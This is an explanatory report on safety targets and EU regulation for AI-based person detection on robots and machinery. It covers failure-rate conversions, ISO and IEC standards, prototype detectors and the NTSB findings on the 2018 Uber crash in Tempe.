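Trials can show whether an alarm comes in time, but someone must still decide how often it may fail. In the European Union, the manufacturer decides first. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to estimate the probability and severity of injury and judge whether the machine needs more protection. It sets no maximum injury rate. Even if a machine meets every requirement, a national authority can demand changes or a withdrawal if it finds that the machine endangers people.

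### Failures per hour

Under ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of machine controls, a designer rates each hazard by how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. These ratings determine the required performance level (PL), from a to e. IEC 61508 has a similar scale of safety integrity levels (SIL). For functions that a machine needs often or all the time, both scales are based on the number of dangerous failures per hour.

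| Dangerous failures per hour, below | One failure in, on average | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.1 years of non-stop running | PL a | – |
| 0.00001 | 11 years | PL b | SIL 1 |
| 0.000003 | 38 years | PL c | SIL 1 |
| 0.000001 | 114 years | PL d | SIL 2 |
| 0.0000001 | 1,140 years | PL e | SIL 3 |

A failure counts as dangerous if it leaves people without the protection they need. A needless stop counts as a safe failure, so these levels don't limit how often a robot stops needlessly. Even a robot that never moves would satisfy all of them, so the operator has to set that limit.

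### From hours to frames

Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, tried to connect such a target with a neural network's miss rate. Their system watches a factory robot arm with three ceiling cameras and stops it when a person comes near. They set PL b as the target for the network. On 2,520 deliberately difficult frames with 7,532 labelled people, the detector missed 1,897 people, or 25.2%. They then asked how many frames in a row the system would have to combine:

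0.2518ⁿ < 0.00001, which gives n ≥ 9

As they point out, this works only if the misses are statistically independent. The units also differ, because the left side is a probability per group of nine frames and the right side is a rate per hour. At ten frames per second, an hour contains 4,000 such groups. If someone is in view for the whole hour, the detector misses them in all nine frames of a group 0.016 times an hour, or once every 61 hours, which is 1,600 times the target. Groups of 15 frames would meet the target. If people are in view for only 36 seconds of each hour, the rate for groups of nine is still 16 times the target. Not every such miss leads to a collision, so a full conversion also needs the probability that the person is within the arm's reach.

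A student thesis from Chalmers University of Technology shows how much the hourly failure rate depends on the number of encounters. In *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026) designed a camera that recognises authorised workers and unlocks the gate to a dangerous machine. They expected about ten uses a year and allowed it to admit 1% of unauthorised people, which they equated with one wrongful entry in ten years. That is about 0.000011 per hour, just above the limit for PL b. A warehouse robot that met 20 people an hour and missed 1% of them would have 0.2 failures an hour, 20,000 times that limit.

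Whether misses are independent across frames matters even more than the units. The next table keeps the single-frame miss rate at 25.2% and changes only how the misses are related. In the middle column, the detector never detects 1% of people, perhaps because they are crouching, and its other misses are independent.

| Frames combined | All misses independent | 1% of people always missed | All misses share a cause |
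|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 2.4% | 25.2% |
| 9 | 0.0004% | 1.0% | 25.2% |
| 15 | 0.0000001% | 1.0% | 25.2% |

If a detector always misses 1% of people, going from nine frames to 15 does not help. Kurzidem and colleagues did find causes shared between frames. Their detector had trouble with a person bending down to tie a shoe and with one whose body was mostly hidden behind a box, and neither situation changes much within a second.

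Combining frames also takes time. At ten frames per second, nine frames take 0.9 seconds, during which a person walking at the 1.6 metres per second assumed by Kurzidem and colleagues covers 1.44 metres. It can also cause more needless stops. If any detection in the group stops the arm and the detector falsely reports a person in 1% of empty frames, 8.6% of nine-frame groups with nobody present cause a needless stop, provided the errors are independent.

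Such low rates are hard to confirm by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system has fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, a team needs about 300,000 hours of operation without one. One robot running day and night would take 34 years, and a hundred would take about four months. PL d requires ten times as long. A conformal guarantee limits a rate per frame or per run, so it must also be converted to a rate per hour.

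### What the standards ask of a camera

IEC 61508 sets the hourly limits in the table for hardware that breaks at random. For design errors, whose rate is hard to estimate, it prescribes methods such as documented requirements, reviews and tests, which become stricter at higher levels. A short image rule fits this approach well, especially in a language like ViSaL, which aims to make code review easier. When a neural detector overlooks a crouching worker, the failure fits neither category well, because no part has broken and no line of code is wrong. Car engineers call such a weakness a functional insufficiency and have a separate standard for it, SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality).

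IEC 61496 covers equipment that senses people without contact, including light curtains, laser scanners and some camera systems. It specifies how a device must react to internal faults and to interference such as strong light, and how to test detection using test pieces of a defined size. These detection tests suit a sensor whose response depends on an object's size, distance and reflectance. They are much less informative about a neural network, which could detect the same test piece every time and still miss a worker in a fire-protection suit.

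ISO 3691-4 requires PL d for detecting people in the case of driverless industrial trucks, which include many warehouse robots. This is ten times stricter than the target of Kurzidem and colleagues. ISO 18497 covers the safety of automated agricultural machinery, including protection against obstacles, and ISO 25119 has its own scale of agricultural performance levels for control systems.

According to Kurzidem and colleagues, the machinery standards mainly require AI to meet the same requirements as conventional software, with little guidance on how to do so. A specification intended to fill this gap, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development when they wrote. They therefore borrowed a procedure from ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles. It has five activities:

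1. Define the safety requirements.
2. Specify and collect data for all the conditions in which the system will operate.
3. Choose the model and the overall design.
4. Measure performance, including the causes of errors.
5. Reduce the remaining weaknesses, then repeat until there is enough evidence for a safety argument.

The procedure is useful because it requires a change whenever the team finds a weakness, but it does not give an acceptable miss rate. For people hidden behind boxes, the team relied on the three camera angles. For unusual poses, they added conventional motion detection, and for unusual clothing, they suggest more varied training images. If these measures are not enough, the procedure allows them to renegotiate the requirement, for example by accepting a slower robot.

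Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson used a similar process to find out what approval would take. They started with a risk analysis, derived safety functions and a required performance level for each, and then wrote requirements for the network and its data. An assurance argument connected each safety goal to evidence. Their best versions classified about 97% of the test images correctly, but the evidence fell well short of what the argument needed. The 1,800 images showed only three people, plus an "unknown" class of backgrounds, objects and noise. The data contained hardly any strangers, although admitting a stranger is the most dangerous error.

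The test set was too small for even a perfect result to prove much. It held a tenth of the images, including about 30 from the unknown class. Thirty correct rejections are compatible with a true error rate of up to 9.5%, and showing that the rate is below 1% would require correctly rejecting about 300 different strangers without a mistake. The design also lacked redundancy, fault diagnosis and an independent monitor. The two students call it a conceptual demonstration that could not be certified in its present form.

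### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Its consolidated text of May 2026 has two lists of products that need special approval procedures. Part A includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that perform safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. Their manufacturers must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Part B includes protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers can assess these themselves, but only if they follow harmonised standards (standards the EU has officially recognised) that cover all the relevant requirements.

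The wording leaves open whether a detector "evolves" if nobody changes its weights after training. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it can, because its behaviour was learned, even if the learning ended before the sale. Intertek has a commercial interest in this reading, which would create more work for testing companies. The *MEG meeting minutes* (2025), from the EU's machinery expert group, record that the group responsible for the official guide was still holding preparatory meetings in January and April 2025.

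For a camera that detects people, it may make little difference at first whether the frozen network falls under Part A. If it doesn't, the camera is probably still a protective device under Part B. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from EUROGIP, a French organisation for occupational risks, notes that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the regulation. Without them, the manufacturer probably needs a notified body for the assessment in either case.

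A hand-written monitor does not evolve under any reading of the term, but a learned monitor, like the detector, may evolve under some readings. Replacing a learned monitor with hand-written image rules would still leave machine learning in the safety function if the robot relies on a neural network to find people. To remove it, something else would have to provide the required protection, with the neural network only as an extra.

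Several general requirements also affect the design of a safety layer. Protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command", which comes close to requiring a monitor that can detect problems such as mud on a camera lens. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if this could create a hazard, so a monitor that relaxed its own threshold after a series of false alarms would be hard to justify. After a stop, an automatic machine may restart by itself if this is safe, which can make false alarms much less disruptive.

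Farm robots and other autonomous mobile machines are subject to further rules. CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published* explains to makers of farm machinery that the robot must stay safe within a defined working area, either through physical borders or by detecting obstacles. The manufacturer can also provide for a human supervisor, who receives alerts and can stop the robot, restart it or send it to a safe position.

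The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of rules for AI in safety functions. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moves most of these requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to write the new rules, which are to apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will therefore work under the general machinery requirements for about a year and a half, probably without the detailed AI rules.

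### Prototypes and certified scanners

Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype based on the same approach as that of Kurzidem and colleagues. The prototype divides the area around a robot arm into three zones. The arm runs at full speed if people are only in the outermost zone, slows if someone enters the middle one and stops if someone enters the innermost. Automated guided vehicles (AGVs), which carry goods through the hall, do not affect its speed. A neural detector distinguishes people from vehicles, and conventional motion detection provides a second check in case the detector doesn't recognise someone. At the end of 2025, the team discussed the prototype with machine builders and the certification organisation TÜV.

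The two checks often fail for different reasons, which makes the combination more promising than two similar neural networks. A worker in a protective suit may confuse the detector but still moves. However, both checks may fail for a worker who lies unconscious on the floor, because the worker is in an unusual pose and motionless. AGVs also move, so the system has to dismiss their motion as harmless to keep the arm running when one passes, and it could mistakenly dismiss a person walking beside the vehicle.

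Motion detection also transfers poorly from fixed cameras to mobile robots. A moving person stands out against a still background, but when the robot drives, the whole image shifts from frame to frame, and the software must first estimate how much of that change comes from the robot's own movement.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net* presents a camera system of this kind as an assistant used alongside light barriers. *Monitoring RAS operation*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, describes a similar demonstrator built for CSI:Cobot, a project on robots that share a workspace with people. A neural network draws boxes around a worker and a robot arm seen from above, and hand-written rules classify the situation by how far the boxes overlap. An overlap of 0 to 10 pixels is a potential danger, and more than 10 is dangerous. The system can also widen the boxes by 5, 10 or 15 centimetres to allow for camera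 calibration errors. Like the conformal margins around boxes, the wider boxes do not protect a worker the network has missed. Wang and colleagues warn against using the system as the only protection.

| System | Use | Status | Published performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTECT | Robot arm in a production cell | Prototype | None for the whole system; 25.2% of people missed per frame in the related test by Kurzidem and colleagues |
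| Safety Net | Assistant alongside light barriers | Demonstrator | None |
| CSI:Cobot system | One worker and one robot arm | Demonstrator | Example images, but no miss rate |
| Chalmers system | Gate to a dangerous machine | Student prototype | About 97% accuracy on images of three people and backgrounds |

None of the four is a certified product, and none runs on a mobile robot. The established product on warehouse robots is the safety laser scanner, which sweeps a beam through a flat plane, usually close to the floor, and stops the robot if anything enters a zone ahead. It detects people even if they are crouching or wearing a protective suit, as long as part of their body crosses the plane. The scanner also stops for pallets and other vehicles, but it can miss a load that hangs above the plane.

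A neural detector's benefits and safety requirements depend on whether it can overrule the scanner. If the scanner can always stop the robot, a detector error cannot remove that protection. The detector can make the robot slow down earlier, but it can't prevent the scanner's needless stops. If the detector can overrule the scanner when it identifies an obstacle as an AGV, the robot can keep working. However, misclassifying one person as an AGV can then release the brakes, so the detector and its monitor would have to meet the full PL d requirement.

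*Safety Net* has the same tension. It adds protection when used alongside light barriers, but the barriers still stop the machine whenever someone crosses them. Fraunhofer IKS also promises higher productivity, which would mostly require relaxing those barriers, and neither project has published the evidence needed to do that.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, was travelling at about 70 km/h. The NTSB, the US transport safety board, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data.

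| Seconds before impact | Driving system |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object and predicts that it will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Lidar classifies her as a bicycle |
| 2.5 | The system predicts that the bicycle will continue along the next lane |
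| 1.5 | She is partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the system recognises an emergency |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | The system suppresses emergency braking |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel, at 63 km/h |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the system discarded an object's earlier positions every time its classification changed, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk.

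Uber included the one-second suppression because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the system did not signal to the operator that the second had begun. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up only about one second before the impact.

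The NTSB's data allow a rough estimate of how much the delay mattered. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and moving at 19.3 metres per second. Stopping in that distance required a deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared, but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up. Immediate braking within those limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 50–55 km/h. With a 0.2-second delay and the full braking that the road surface allowed, the impact speed would have been about 23 km/h.

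A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have helped more, because the car was about 48 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's limits. The car had therefore already missed its best chance to avoid the crash when the suppression removed the last opportunity to make it less severe.

The car also had a second safety layer, Volvo's own emergency braking, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed ideal sensors, so the real result could have been worse.

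One crash is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and a slow robot has more options than a car. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot travels 1.5 metres during a one-second wait, compared with 19 metres for the car, and it can usually stop without another vehicle hitting it from behind. In both cases, a filter that waits for confirmation uses up stopping distance, and it does most harm when the wait starts after the safety margin has gone. The Safety Shell of Hanselaar and colleagues also waits before it reacts, but only while enough time remains for an emergency manoeuvre, whereas Uber's system began to wait after that time had run out.

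After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it can no longer avoid a collision. Engineers can check a mobile robot for the same two weaknesses.

### Stops and misses in daily operation

An operator needs to know the number of needless stops per hour and missed people per encounter in daily use. None of the industrial sources above reports either figure for a warehouse, delivery or farm robot. At ten frames per second, a limit of one needless stop an hour allows one isolated false alarm in 36,000 frames. The 5% false-alarm rate of Zimmermann and colleagues is 1,800 times as high.

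The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle struck the test car in 33 of them, and 25 of those were rear-end crashes. Needless braking can contribute to such crashes, so Uber's concern about false alarms is understandable. However, the totals don't separate crashes involving needless braking from ordinary traffic accidents.

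The new EU rules will produce more data on machines, but the public may see little of it. Member states must send accident data to the European Commission every five years, and the Commission must publish a report on it. This data leaves out needless stops and missed detections that hurt nobody. The logs of individual robots could show both. The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year, but only so that national authorities can check compliance on request.
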